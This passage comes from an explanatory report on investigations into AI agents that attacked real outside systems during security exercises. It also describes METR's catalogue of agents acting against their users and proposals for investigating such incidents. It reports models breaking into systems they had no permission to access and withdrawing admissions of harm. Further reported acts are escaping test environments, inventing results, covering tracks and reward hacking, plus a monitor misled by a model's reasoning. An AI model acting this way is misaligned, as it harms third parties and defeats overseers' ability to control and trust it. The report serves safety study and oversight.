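Mythos 5's answers to questions were also unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Tools for interpreting the model's internal states sometimes indicated that the internet was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. Anthropic gave this evidence little weight because such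 tools can invent explanations.

### Different mistakes behind similar acts

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and attacked it. It wrote openly that the site and its users were real. When researchers asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the company's system. Its case resembles that of Morissette, who knew what he was taking but said he thought the Air Force had abandoned it.

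Tests with edited records support this account. With the original record, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Additional proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. But Opus 4.7's reasoning hardly ever addressed whether it had permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, its answer was always that nobody had.

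An unnamed research model tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out whether the internet was real. It ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, and when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped. The name mattered, but the decision to stop was partly luck, so the original run is weaker evidence than it seems that the model sincerely believed in the replica. A judge who saw only that run could easily have thought the model more careful than it was.

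The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally broke its target and could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then broke into an outside system that it described as part of the exercise. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth.

A chain of thought can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads models' records and looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it believed the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the incident involving the unnamed research model if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. An investigator therefore has good reason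 to judge the actions both with and without the chain of thought, and to look closely wherever the two judgements differ.

### Catalogues of incidents

Inquiries like these take weeks and cover very few cases. A catalogue that records incidents and sorts them by type of act can cover many more. In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included agents escaping from test environments, gaining access rights they were not supposed to have, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks.

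A list like this shows that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated and that the problem is not confined to one company. Developers can also use it to see which acts to guard against. But no one can calculate a rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how often agents had the opportunity. The list may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth Claude incident. Its later search of about 481 million found the same four and no others as serious, although in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

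Some of the categories also include a judgement about intent. "Covering tracks" describes what the agent was trying to achieve, and "inventing results" could cover a lie or a confused guess. The Hugging Face agents falsified records, but apparently to pass a test rather than to hide from people. Someone who classified this as concealment and assumed that the agents wanted to escape human control would be applying a fixed presumption.

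The next table puts together five cases that a catalogue could list under one heading, unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

| Agent | What it wrote about the target | What stopped it in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Real, and outside the task | Nobody has run the test on the main model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | A plain statement that the target was real |
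| Anthropic's research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A clear statement that it had no permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Anthropic has not reported such a test |

The differences affect what a developer should do. A clear notice about permission would probably have prevented most of the harm from Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's agents already knew that they had no permission, so a notice would have given them no new information. A secure barrier is useful whatever the motive. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

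METR's proposal combines the two approaches. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. An investigation would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in their training. To do this, METR says, investigators need complete records, interviews with staff, access to the training data and the ability to run the models themselves. At OpenAI, the investigators had nearly complete records and interviews with staff, but they could not run the main model, and the training was outside their scope.

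Anthropic has tried to fill part of that gap with a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack in the copy. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Such training is therefore a plausible cause of what happened at OpenAI, but only an examination of OpenAI's own training could show whether it was the actual cause. METR has also agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.
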